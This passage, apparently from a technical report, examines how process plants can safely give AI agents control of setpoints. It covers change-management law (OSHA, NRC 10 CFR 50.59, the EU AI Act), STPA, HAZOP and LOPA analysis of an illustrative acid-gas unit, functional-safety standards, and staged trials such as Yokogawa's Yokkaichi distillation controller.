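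Plants already treat safe operating limits in a similar way. Paragraph (l) of OSHA's rule does not explicitly require a separate form for each change, so a plan that addressed the paragraph's five considerations for a defined set of updates could plausibly comply, although OSHA might read the rule differently. The employer would still have to inform and train workers whenever an update affected their jobs.

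The approach fits plants less well in other respects. FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan from outside, whereas an employer under OSHA's rule approves its own changes. One engineering group could write the plan, run the tests and pass the results, so someone outside the project should approve the plan and check some of the updates. Plants also have less data to test on. A device maker may be able to test on patients from many hospitals, but a column has a single history with perhaps two or three cooling failures. A simulator can supply more data, but its errors can then affect the test results.

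Small changes can also add up. If each monthly version may differ from the last by 0.1 tonnes an hour in its response to a given upset, the difference after a year could be 1.2 tonnes an hour, more than half the width of the approved range. The plant should therefore compare each new version with the version it originally reviewed as well as with the previous one.

### When a nuclear plant must ask first

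Companies that run US nuclear plants must decide, before making a change, whether it needs the regulator's approval. The test is in 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*. They assess the change against the final safety analysis report, in which the company describes the plant and shows that it is safe.

The rule's definition of a change suits AI better than OSHA's. The rule covers any modification that affects a design function or the "method of performing or controlling the function". It also covers procedures, including the operator actions and response times that the safety report assumes. If the report relies on an operator to restore cooling water within ten minutes, giving that job to an AI system is a change even if every pump and valve stays the same.

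The company first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, the operating requirements that form part of the licence. If so, it needs a licence amendment. It also needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the report evaluates
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety
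- create the possibility of a different type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from an evaluation method that the report uses to establish safety

If none of these applies, the company can make the change without an amendment. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why it did not need one, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

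Suppose an AI system takes over two feedwater pumps that the plant's safety analysis report describes as failing one at a time. If one bad reading could make the system stop both, the malfunction would have a different result from those in the report, and the company would need a license amendment. It could decide this without estimating how often the malfunction might happen. The criteria that depend on a "minimal increase" do require some estimate of likelihood, which is difficult to make for a trained model with little operating history.

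The NRC has proposed loosening the rule. Companies could use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). They could also change some evaluation methods without NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for verifying and validating those methods and dealing with their uncertainty. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that, according to NRC Chairman Ho Nieh, the agency was aiming for Commission review of a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The proposal is not specific to AI, but it would put more weight on probability estimates, which are weakest for new kinds of software.

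Refineries and chemical works could use the same criteria to decide which changes a site manager may approve and which should go to an independent safety group.

### Substantial modification under EU law

The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower test. Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change, made after a system is on the market or in service, that its provider (usually the developer) did not plan for in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. The conformity assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

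Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same plant continues to use it. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exception is similar to FDA's predetermined change control plans. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. A plant might do this by running a high-risk tool in closed-loop mode when the supplier had it assessed only for giving advice.

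Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limitations, override their output and stop them. Article 26 applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. A plant that buys a system with an effective override could therefore still break the law if nobody on the night shift is trained to use it.

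These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and AI at a chemical works does not automatically count as one. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Safety components are parts whose failure could endanger people or property. This can include AI at a gas pipeline or a nuclear power station, but not at a works that makes solvents, even if an explosion there would be just as dangerous. AI at a chemical works can still come under the Act if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under certain EU product laws, such as those on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres.

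The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for critical infrastructure, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for AI in regulated products.

| AI system | Position under the AI Act | High-risk duties start |
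|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of gas, electricity, heating or water | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs third-party assessment | High-risk under Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery | Annex I, Section B; mainly under machinery law | Most do not apply directly |
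| Optimiser on a chemical column, with no safety role | Not high-risk by these routes | Not applicable |

Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A large update could therefore bring an older system under the Act.

Legal commentators disagree about whether the August 2028 date applies to machinery. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists machinery among the products with that date, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendment moved it to Section B to avoid two overlapping sets of obligations. Cooley's account is more specific, and it fits A&O Shearman's report that the amendment also changed the Machinery Regulation. The move was a compromise, since the European Parliament had wanted to exempt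 all the regulated product sectors from the Act (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*).

The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers equipment such as compressors, powered pumps and robots. Under its own definition, a substantial modification is a change, including one made by digital means, that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain additional protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A software update to a compressor could meet this definition. The distillation column has no drive system, so it is not machinery. For a similar update to the column's steam controller, the plant would normally rely on its own management-of-change procedure, which the Seveso III Directive requires if the site holds enough dangerous material.

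## Assessing the hazards of giving AI more control

When an AI system moves from advisory to closed-loop mode, nobody checks its output before it reaches a valve. The hazard review has to establish what could go wrong as a result, how often it could happen, and what would stop it. A unit with two linked variables shows more of the difficulties than the distillation column, which had one variable to control.

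### An agent on an acid-gas removal unit

Natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide (H₂S), which is poisonous. Both form acids in water, so engineers call them acid gases. To remove them, a gas plant sends the raw gas up through a tower, the *absorber*, while a solvent that binds them runs down. The treated gas leaves at the top for the export pipeline. The solvent goes to a second tower, the *regenerator*, where a steam-heated *reboiler* drives off the acid gases. It then returns to the absorber.

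The plant is invented and all its numbers are illustrative. Each hour it circulates 200 m³ of solvent and uses 24 tonnes of steam, or 120 kg per cubic metre of solvent. The treated gas normally contains 2 parts per million (ppm) of H₂S. An analyser sounds an alarm at 4 ppm, and the SIS, which has its own analyser, closes the export valve at 10 ppm.

For the past year an AI agent has recommended solvent and steam flows, and the operators have entered them. Management now wants the agent to set both flows itself. Steam is the unit's largest energy cost, and the operators use more of it than they strictly need. The review team needs the information in this table to judge the proposal.

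| Information | Acid-gas agent |
|---|---|
| Current authority | Recommends flows; cannot write to the DCS |
| Proposed authority | Solvent 180–220 m³/h and steam 22–26 t/h, in normal running only |
| Data sources | Treated-gas analyser, flow and temperature transmitters, one laboratory sample of solvent per shift |
| Failure behaviour | If the agent stops, the DCS holds the last setpoints; if it keeps running on bad data, nothing detects this |
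| Affected procedures | Routine steam adjustment, response to the H₂S alarm, running without the agent |
| Staffing | One console operator, who also runs two other units |

Failure behaviour is usually the hardest entry to complete. A supplier can easily explain what happens when the server stops, but an agent that keeps running and makes wrong decisions is more dangerous because its setpoints look normal. CISA and its partners advise plants to make suppliers disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They also note that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in training data. For example, a year of records from this unit might not include a solvent pump failure.

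The same agencies encourage designs that push data out of the control network, so that an AI system has no persistent access to the network. An advisory agent can work this way, but an agent that writes setpoints needs a route back in, so the team also needs someone who can assess what an intruder could do with that route.

The proposal carries a risk even if the agent never makes a mistake. To save steam, the agent would let H₂S in the treated gas rise from 2 ppm to 3.5 ppm. A disturbance that adds 1 ppm currently brings the level to 3 ppm, which requires no action. Under the proposal, the same disturbance would bring it to 4.5 ppm and sound the alarm. The team should therefore review the agent's H₂S target along with its flow limits.

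### Examining one command with STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to address accidents that unsafe commands can cause even when every component works as designed. The team first lists the hazards and diagrams who or what controls each part of the unit and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, it then looks for conditions in which the command would be hazardous. Finally, it works out why a controller might issue the command in those conditions.

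On the acid-gas unit, the operator supervises the agent, the agent sends setpoints to the DCS, and the DCS moves the valves. The table shows how the agent's command to increase reboiler steam could be unsafe in each of the four ways that STPA considers. Wrong duration has two rows because a command can stop too soon or last too long.

| Form of the command | Situation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
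| Not given | H₂S in the raw gas rises, but the agent leaves steam at 24 t/h | The solvent returns to the absorber still carrying H₂S, and the treated gas exceeds its limit |
| Given wrongly | The solvent pump has stopped, and the agent adds steam | The solvent left in the reboiler overheats and can damage the equipment |
| Wrong time or order | The agent raises solvent to 220 m³/h and adds steam ten minutes later | Steam per cubic metre drops from 120 kg to 109, so the regenerator cleans the solvent less thoroughly |
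| Wrong duration: stopped too soon | The agent cuts steam as soon as the analyser reading recovers | Poorly cleaned solvent is still circulating, and H₂S rises again |
| Wrong duration: held too long | The raw gas recovers, but the agent keeps steam at 26 t/h | Excess vapour overloads the regenerator's condenser and raises the pressure |

It is easy to stop too soon on this unit. Its 100 m³ of solvent takes half an hour to circulate once, so a good reading at the analyser does not mean that all the solvent is clean.

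Looking for causes can lead the team to a specific remedy. Suppose the operators always raised the steam before the solvent, but the plant's data archive kept only hourly averages. The two moves would appear simultaneous in the training data, so the agent could not have learned their order. More training on the same archive would not help, but a simple rule in the DCS could block any increase in solvent until the steam has risen.

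STPA treats the operator, like the agent, as a controller. The operator's command to take the agent out of service can come too late or at a bad moment, so the team should examine it in the same way as the agent's commands.

### What a HAZOP finds

Most process plants already have a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method developed at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s. A team works through the plant's drawings one section at a time and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with variables such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each combination that could happen, the team records the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards.

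The team would consider "less flow" in the reboiler's steam line. A closed valve, a failed controller or a boiler trip could cause it, and the treated gas would then contain too much H₂S. The plant's existing study probably already includes this. A hurried team could add "agent error" to the list of causes, see that the consequences and safeguards had not changed, and move on.

HAZOP is better than STPA at finding physical hazards that have little to do with the agent. For example, a team that considers "less level" at the bottom of the absorber can see that high-pressure gas could escape down the solvent line into equipment built for a lower pressure. An STPA team that looked only at the steam command would miss this. But a standard HAZOP could easily miss the wrong-order case, in which both flows stay inside their permitted ranges throughout. HAZOP teams can add guide words such as "early",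 "late", "before" and "after", so the weakness is partly in how they apply the method.

STPA also has a practical limit, because the work grows with the number of setpoints an agent can change. A team can cover the acid-gas agent's two setpoints in a few days. For an agent with write access to 500 setpoints, the team would have 2,000 forms of command to examine before considering any plant conditions, and restricting the agent's access would take less work than analysing it. For the acid-gas unit, it makes sense to update the existing HAZOP and add an STPA of the agent's commands.

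### Estimating how often an accident would happen

Neither HAZOP nor STPA produces a frequency. *Layers of protection analysis* (LOPA) takes one accident scenario from those studies and estimates how often it would occur:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × P₁ × P₂ × …

The initiating frequency is how often the first failure happens, and each P is the probability that one protection layer fails when the plant needs it. In this scenario, the agent cuts the steam too far and gas with a dangerous amount of H₂S enters the export pipeline. Suppose the agent makes such an error 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to correct it after one alarm in ten, and the SIS fails to close the export valve one time in a hundred:

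0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of the first failure and of each other.

Now suppose the agent and the alarm use the same analyser, and it sticks at 2 ppm. The gas appears cleaner than the agent's target, so the agent cuts the steam. The H₂S rises, but the reading does not, and the alarm never sounds. The operator has no warning to respond to, so the probability that this layer fails is 1:

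0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

The accident is now ten times more likely, although the agent, the operator and the SIS are each as reliable as before. If the SIS also used that analyser, nothing would stop the gas and the accident frequency would be 0.1 a year.

In practice only some of the agent's errors would disable the warning. If that fraction is c, the frequency is:

0.1 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.1] × 0.01

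If c is 0.2, this gives 0.00028 a year, nearly three times the original estimate. A team that does not know c should assume it is 1 until someone has traced the agent's inputs and the alarm's inputs back to separate instruments.

An agent can also delay the discovery of a slow fault by compensating for it. If a heat exchanger slowly fouls, the agent can add a little steam each day and keep the treated gas at 3.5 ppm. Operators adjusting the steam by hand would have noticed that they needed more. With the agent in control, the first sign might come when the agent reaches its limit of 26 tonnes an hour, and by then the unit has no steam in reserve.

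The 0.1 for the operator's response to the alarm needs checking too. It holds only if the operator has time to respond and is still paying attention to a unit that the agent normally runs. Closed-loop mode also removes the chance the operator had in advisory mode to reject a bad recommendation before it reached the valve. LOPA would have given little extra credit for that check, though, because the same person answered the alarm.

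### Where the agent's failure rate comes from

The first number in the calculation, 0.1 dangerous failures a year, is the least well supported. Under IEC 61511, engineers cannot assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about 0.09 times a year. The 0.1 is therefore close to the best value they could claim even for conventional controls, which have decades of failure records.

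Suppose the agent made no dangerous recommendations during its one year in advisory mode. If errors occur at random and at a constant rate, then at 95 per cent confidence the highest rate consistent with an error-free record is about 3 divided by the number of years. One year without an error therefore shows only that the rate is below about 3 a year, and it would take 30 such years to support a rate of 0.1 a year. At 3 errors a year, the accident frequency would be 0.003 a year even if the protection layers were independent.

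Simulated upsets can add evidence, but only about the upsets that someone thought to simulate. Belliardi (2026) raises further doubts in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, arguing that probabilistic behaviour makes risk difficult to quantify, that engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident, and that a fix may require retraining the whole model instead of patching one component. He is secretary of the IEC committee responsible for industrial automation standards, but the opinions in his slides are his own.

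It is safer to assume a pessimistic error rate for the agent and check whether the other layers are good enough. At one error a year, the example gives 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. If the company's target is 0.0001, the plant needs another independent layer that fails no more than one time in ten, such as a minimum steam flow that the agent cannot change. The case for closed-loop mode then depends much less on how reliable anyone believes the agent to be.

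### How nuclear regulators review changes to human actions

LOPA represents the operator with a single number, which doesn't show whether a person on shift could do the job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for this, *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764), which sets out how its staff decide which changes to operators' work deserve close attention. The 2007 revision was still the newest one the NRC listed in August 2026.

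The procedure begins with a risk screening. For a company that submits risk calculations, it has four steps:

1. Analysts calculate how much the whole modification changes the core damage frequency, meaning how often they expect damage to the reactor core. They do the same for large, early releases of radioactive material.
2. They set the probability that the operator fails to 1 and recalculate the risk. The ratio of the new risk to the old is the action's *risk achievement worth*. A second measure gives the action's share of the total risk.
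3. Reviewers consider what the calculation leaves out, such as how well the design supports the operator's task.
4. They combine these results and place the action in a high, medium or low risk level.

The earlier acid-gas calculation was a small version of step 2. Setting the operator's failure probability to 1 raised the accident frequency from 0.0001 to 0.001, so the operator's response has a risk achievement worth of 10 in that scenario.

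The risk level determines the depth of the human-factors review. At the low level, reviewers usually only confirm that the action belongs at that level. A medium-level review covers analysis, displays, procedures, training and a check that operators can perform the action. A high-level review uses most of NUREG-0711, the NRC's model for reviewing a plant's whole human-factors programme. *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* (2025) describes the model as twelve elements in four phases: planning and analysis, design, verification and validation, and implementation and operation. The sixth element identifies the most important human actions, so that designers can make errors less likely and help staff detect and recover from them.

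The NRC was concerned about plants that replaced automatic safety actions with manual ones, and its guidance's example of a "new action" is a job that moves from automation to the operators. Introducing an AI agent moves work the other way, but work returns to the operators whenever the acid-gas agent fails. The operator then has to notice the failure, take over two flows and steady the unit, a task that did not exist when operators set the flows themselves. A review team that lists only the tasks the agent takes over would miss this new one. The NRC warns its staff that some applications do not identify the human actions they affect.

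Process plants could adopt most of this. Few have a risk model of the whole site, but the NRC also has a method for applications without risk calculations, which relies on generic information and judgement. A refinery could use LOPA results in a similar way. An agent that summarises the shift log would get a brief check. The acid-gas agent would get a full review of staffing, displays, procedures and training, including a test of whether one operator responsible for three units can take over in time.

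A LOPA result covers one accident scenario, whereas a nuclear plant's core damage frequency combines many. If the acid-gas agent could start six different accidents, each at 0.0001 a year, every worksheet would meet the company's target, but the total would be 0.0006 a year. The team should add up the frequencies of all the scenarios in which the agent appears.

### What functional-safety standards say about AI

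*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on protective systems, such as the SIS, working correctly. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from which IEC 61511 derives. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in protective systems that gives guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report's full text.

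The report gives an example scheme that sorts AI by its connection with a safety function. The right-hand column shows how the scheme applies to the gas plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | On the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to close the export valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for faults in the SIS analyser |
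| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop a safety system | A model helps engineers write the trip logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The agent changes how often the SIS has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation and control to have no effect on it | A model on the business network forecasts steam costs |

The acid-gas agent belongs at Level C, since ISO and IEC's example of that level is AI that changes the demand on a safety system. A project team might have assumed that functional safety did not cover the agent because it cannot touch the SIS.

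A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no such methods are known. Deep-learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III. At Levels A to C, the scheme allows learning only during development and offers no suitable methods for Class III. A plant with a Class III agent therefore has to either strengthen the separation until the agent qualifies for Level D or keep the agent in a role where it cannot affect the demand on the SIS.

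According to the report, each dangerous scenario identified in the hazard analysis should have test data that covers its reasonable variations. The STPA table above could therefore be the start of a test list for the agent, with several versions of each row.

ISO and IEC do not treat a human supervisor as a sufficient safeguard in every case. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a driver who takes over from an autonomous car because it seems to be driving too carefully, unaware that there is black ice. An operator on the gas unit could make the same mistake by cutting the steam the agent had set because it seemed wasteful, unaware that H₂S in the raw gas had risen.

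A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to the German standards institute's entry for the first part (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*), it will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a design tool. Plants would use it alongside the existing standards. Belliardi's slides showed all three parts and the third edition of IEC 61508 still in progress in May 2026. The third part (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*) contains examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2025) examined TR 5469 and stated their conclusion in their paper's title, *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*.

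### Should a safety function contain a learned component?

Some existing standards forbid AI in safety functions. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that if he used AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he had taken the risk. One day they might instead ask why he had not used AI that would have prevented an accident. He reports that some people think that day will never come and others think it already has, perhaps for applications with fewer inputs.

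The argument for giving AI more control is strongest where conventional instruments detect a hazard poorly. A model that recognises a gas leak from camera images or sound could raise the alarm before the gas reached a fixed detector. A small model with few inputs may also be simple enough for engineers to check completely, which would greatly weaken the usual objection to learned software.

The argument against giving a learned model a safety function is mainly that its reliability is hard to demonstrate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a safety function fails no more than once in a hundred demands, a plant would need about 300 independent demands without a failure. In the original acid-gas calculation, the agent's errors place a demand on the SIS once in a hundred years, so 300 demands would take 30,000 years. For a conventional SIS, engineers instead calculate reliability from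 the failure rates of its sensors, logic and valves, and test those parts regularly. A learned model has no comparable failure rate for an input unlike anything in its training data. The report by ISO and IEC adds that continued learning can favour common conditions at the expense of rare, critical ones, which are the conditions a safety function is meant to handle.

On the acid-gas unit, the case for a learned trip is weak. The SIS has to compare one H₂S reading with one threshold, and a conventional system does this well. Where no instrument measures the hazard directly, a plant could add a learned detector alongside the conventional SIS and let it raise an alarm or start a shutdown, but never block one. In the LOPA, the team would give the detector a failure probability of 1, so the plant would have to meet its target without it. Adding the detector would not weaken the existing protection,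 provided false alarms are rare. Unnecessary shutdowns carry their own risks, and operators who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

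## Introducing AI control in stages

A hazard review can show which of an agent's commands would be dangerous, but not how often the agent will issue them. The gas plant can get some idea of how often by giving the agent a little authority at a time and taking it back if something goes wrong. The table divides this process into five stages. The periods and limits are examples, and a more dangerous unit would need stricter ones.

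| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to advance | Who authorises the advance | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Controls a computer model of the unit | Passes every test, including one for each unsafe command in the hazard review | The unit's control engineer | A failed test, after which engineers retrain it |
| Live data | Reads the real instruments but sends its output only to a log | Four weeks of stable output; an explanation for every large difference from the operators' settings | Operations manager | Output that nobody can explain |
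| Advisory mode | Recommends flows, which the operator enters | Three months without a dangerous recommendation; an explanation for every rejected one | Site manager and a safety engineer from outside the project | A dangerous recommendation |
| Closed-loop mode, narrow limits | Sets steam between 23.5 and 24.5 t/h; solvent stays at 200 m³/h | Six months without a dangerous command; every shift has practised taking over | The same two people, through a new change request | A dangerous command, or a takeover for safety reasons |
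| Wider limits | Moves in steps towards 22–26 t/h of steam and 180–220 m³/h of solvent | The same evidence for each further step | The same two people | The same events, or a plant change that the approval did not cover |

The agent has already spent a year in advisory mode, so management's proposal to give it the full ranges at once would skip the stage with narrow limits. One change request could describe all the stages in advance, but someone still has to review the evidence and sign for each step. The operator on shift should be able to return the agent to advisory mode at any time without asking anyone, but only the people who authorised closed-loop mode should be able to restore it.

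The plant also has to define what counts as a dangerous command before the trial begins. On this unit, it could be any command that would raise the H₂S in the treated gas above 4 ppm if nobody corrected it. The count of dangerous commands should include those that operators cancelled in time, because otherwise an unsafe agent could appear safe when an alert crew was catching its errors.

### Testing before the AI moves a valve

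A butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, went through most of these stages. Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber, and the plant belonged to the chemical company JSR before becoming part of ENEOS Materials in 2022. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points, using waste heat where possible to save steam. Rain and snow disturbed the column, and conventional automation could not keep the liquid level steady, so operators set two valves by hand.

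Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the AI, describes an 18-month project that began in August 2020 (Yokogawa, 2022). Its engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and used it to train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns to favour the actions that score well. The team then checked the controller against past operating data, including how it behaved when problems occurred, and against live data. They assessed whether its control was stable, the product met its specification and veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

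Live data can reveal that an agent misreads an instrument or produces wild output in conditions the simulator left out, but not how the agent's own choices would affect the plant. If the acid-gas agent logs 23 tonnes an hour while the operator enters 24, every later reading reflects the 24. An agent that overcorrects may look steady because its corrections never reach the unit.

Advisory mode tests some of those choices. At Yokkaichi, operators typed the controller's valve positions into the DCS themselves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account based partly on interviews with plant staff. The most useful record from this stage is the list of recommendations that operators reject, with their reasons. Suppose the acid-gas operators reject 60 of 2,000 recommendations, 40 out of personal preference and 20 because a maintenance crew had phoned the control room.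 Those 20 rejections relied on information that the agent doesn't have and will still lack in closed-loop mode. A year with no rejections isn't necessarily reassuring, because the operators may have stopped checking the recommendations.

Some companies have stayed at this stage. The German chemical company Evonik uses a set of models called COMPAS at its Marl and Antwerp sites. One application is the separation of 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from similar hydrocarbons. Evonik first simulated more than a million operating scenarios, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The models use current process data to recommend an efficient way to run the plant, and the operator makes the final decision and carries it out.

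Evonik reports that steam consumption fell by about 6 per cent in the first applications. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, Evonik's researchers reported in a paper that average daily steam use on the 1-butene column fell by 6 per cent after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024. This reduction was measured, but other changes, such as a different feed, may also have contributed to it. Evonik's figure of 9 to 18 per cent is a projection of what the models might save in the long term.

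Part of the saving comes from running closer to the product specification, with less of the safety margin that operators traditionally keep. Chemical Processing reports that Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the models' results to the control system. That would move the control boundary, and the record from advisory use would provide only part of the evidence needed to support the change. A fault can go unnoticed when an operator enters a new value once an hour, then appear when software enters one every minute.

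### Closing the loop at Yokkaichi

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the Yokkaichi controller directly set how far each of the two valves opened. It ran for 35 days (840 hours), and the plant sold the product made during that time. The controller had more direct authority than the acid-gas agent would have, since that agent would only send setpoints to the DCS. The plant kept its existing interlocks, and the project team planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

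Yokogawa reported that people only had to monitor the column and that "basically, no human intervention was required". In later interviews, one member of staff recalled that operators called several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa does not report whether they stopped it, or whether they needed permission to. An operator who feels obliged to phone someone first might stop it too late.

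The staff interviewed said they were not worried about the AI because they could always stop it and return to normal DCS operation. But the DCS had never been able to control these two valves on its own, so returning to normal meant returning to manual control. The fallback therefore depends on operators still being able to do a task that the AI now does every day.

After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for almost a year, and in March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. The companies reported that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, based on the amount previously needed to maintain the liquid level, but did not publish the underlying data. They also reported no problems as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year.

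Yokogawa's two accounts of the shutdown are hard to reconcile. In 2023, Yokogawa said the same AI model could remain in use after the plant was modified, and presented this as evidence of robustness. In the later account, Yokogawa describes a new version of the model that went into operation in April 2022. Both could be true if the old model still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. But then the 35 days and the following year were tests of different versions, so the two records cannot simply be added together.

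### What 35 clean days prove

The rule for the acid-gas agent's error-free year, 3 divided by the length of the record, works for days as well. If a controller issues dangerous commands at random, at an average rate of r a day, the probability of n days without one is e^(−rn). The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

For 35 days, this is about 0.086 a day. Even if nothing dangerous happened at Yokkaichi, the trial alone could not rule out that the controller does something dangerous every 12 days on average. Counting the trial as 840 hours instead of 35 days gives the same rate, 3/840 an hour.

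As the next table shows, 35 days are too few to distinguish a very good controller from a mediocre one, so the controller may have been better than the bound.

| True rate of dangerous commands | Chance of 35 clean days |
|---|---|
| Once a week | 0.7% |
| Once a month | 32% |
| Once a year | 91% |
| Once in ten years | 99% |

A 35-day trial without a failure is therefore good evidence that a controller doesn't fail every week, but very little evidence that it doesn't fail once a year, which would still be unacceptable on most hazardous units. The same trial gives much better evidence about energy use, because every hour of running adds another measurement of steam.

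The formula also assumes that the days are independent. Consecutive days often have similar weather, feed and equipment, so 35 of them may provide less evidence than 35 independent days would. The first Yokkaichi trial took place entirely in winter, so continuing it through the other seasons was valuable.

Running the same controller on more columns would collect experience faster. Ten columns provide ten years of operation in one year, and a supplier is well placed to combine their records. But columns that use the same model also share its weaknesses. If the model handles a blocked condenser badly, running it on ten columns with clean condensers will not reveal the fault.

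The main weakness of any trial on a running plant is that it tests the agent only on what happens during the trial. If the acid-gas unit's solvent pump fails once every two years, a 35-day trial has about a 5 per cent chance of including a failure. Plant staff shouldn't stop the pump to see whether the agent damages the reboiler, so they have to get that evidence elsewhere.

### Where simulators mislead

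Engineers can simulate pump failures as often as they like. If they simulate 300 varied failures, which would take 600 years to occur on the real unit, and the agent responds safely every time, the same formula gives an upper bound of 3/300, or one wrong response in a hundred failures.

This bound applies to the simulated unit, and to the real one only if the simulator is accurate. If there is a one in ten chance that the simulator misrepresents a pump failure badly enough to hide a wrong response, running 3,000 cases instead of 300 would not reduce that chance.

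A simulator built from design information models the plant as designed. The real plant may have a fouled heat exchanger, a valve that sticks or an analyser that reads late. If the simulated reboiler responds to steam within a minute but the real one takes six, an agent that acts every minute could add steam six times before the first addition had any effect. It would overshoot, cut the steam and overshoot again. The agent would pass every test on the simulator that trained it, because the tests would contain the same error as the training. A log of its output on live data would not expose the problem, and slow manual entry in advisory mode might also conceal it, so the problem could first appear in closed-loop mode.

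Comparing the simulator with plant records catches some errors, but mostly in normal operation. Evonik notes that historical data cover only a fraction of a plant's possible states and that some states have never occurred. Its engineers therefore use physical models to generate training data for the rest. This is better than relying on an AI model to extrapolate, but the generated data cannot be checked against plant records because there are none for those states.

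*Surrogate models*, which are fast AI models that imitate a slower simulation, introduce another source of error. *Reusable surrogate models for distillation columns* (2026) reports that they usually cover only a narrow range of chemicals and operating conditions. If a plant changes its feed, the surrogate may continue to give precise answers outside its tested range.

Engineers can reduce these problems by testing the agent on a simulator it did not train on, preferably one built by a different team. They can also vary the uncertain quantities, for example by running every upset with reboiler delays of one, three, six and ten minutes. Other tests can feed the agent frozen or missing readings. If the agent passes only with the one-minute delay, engineers need to measure the actual delay at the plant.

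### Why the first limits should be narrow

Limits on the agent's authority restrict the damage it can do even if the simulator was wrong. With steam limited to between 23.5 and 24.5 tonnes an hour and solvent fixed at 200 m³/h, the agent can supply no less than 117.5 kg of steam per cubic metre of solvent, which is only 2 per cent below the usual 120 kg.

Before the agent receives this range, operators can hold the steam at 23.5 tonnes by hand for several hours and monitor the H₂S in the treated gas. If it settles at 2.5 ppm, no steady setting available to the agent should raise it to the 4 ppm alarm in normal running. The plant can rely on this without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. The plant must also limit how quickly the agent can change the steam, because the test does not cover repeated swings between the two ends of the range.

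The full ranges are much harder to test this way. They would let the agent combine 22 tonnes of steam with 220 m³ of solvent, or 100 kg of steam per cubic metre, which is 17 per cent below normal. Operators would have to approach that combination in steps, and they might find that the agent should never be allowed to use it.

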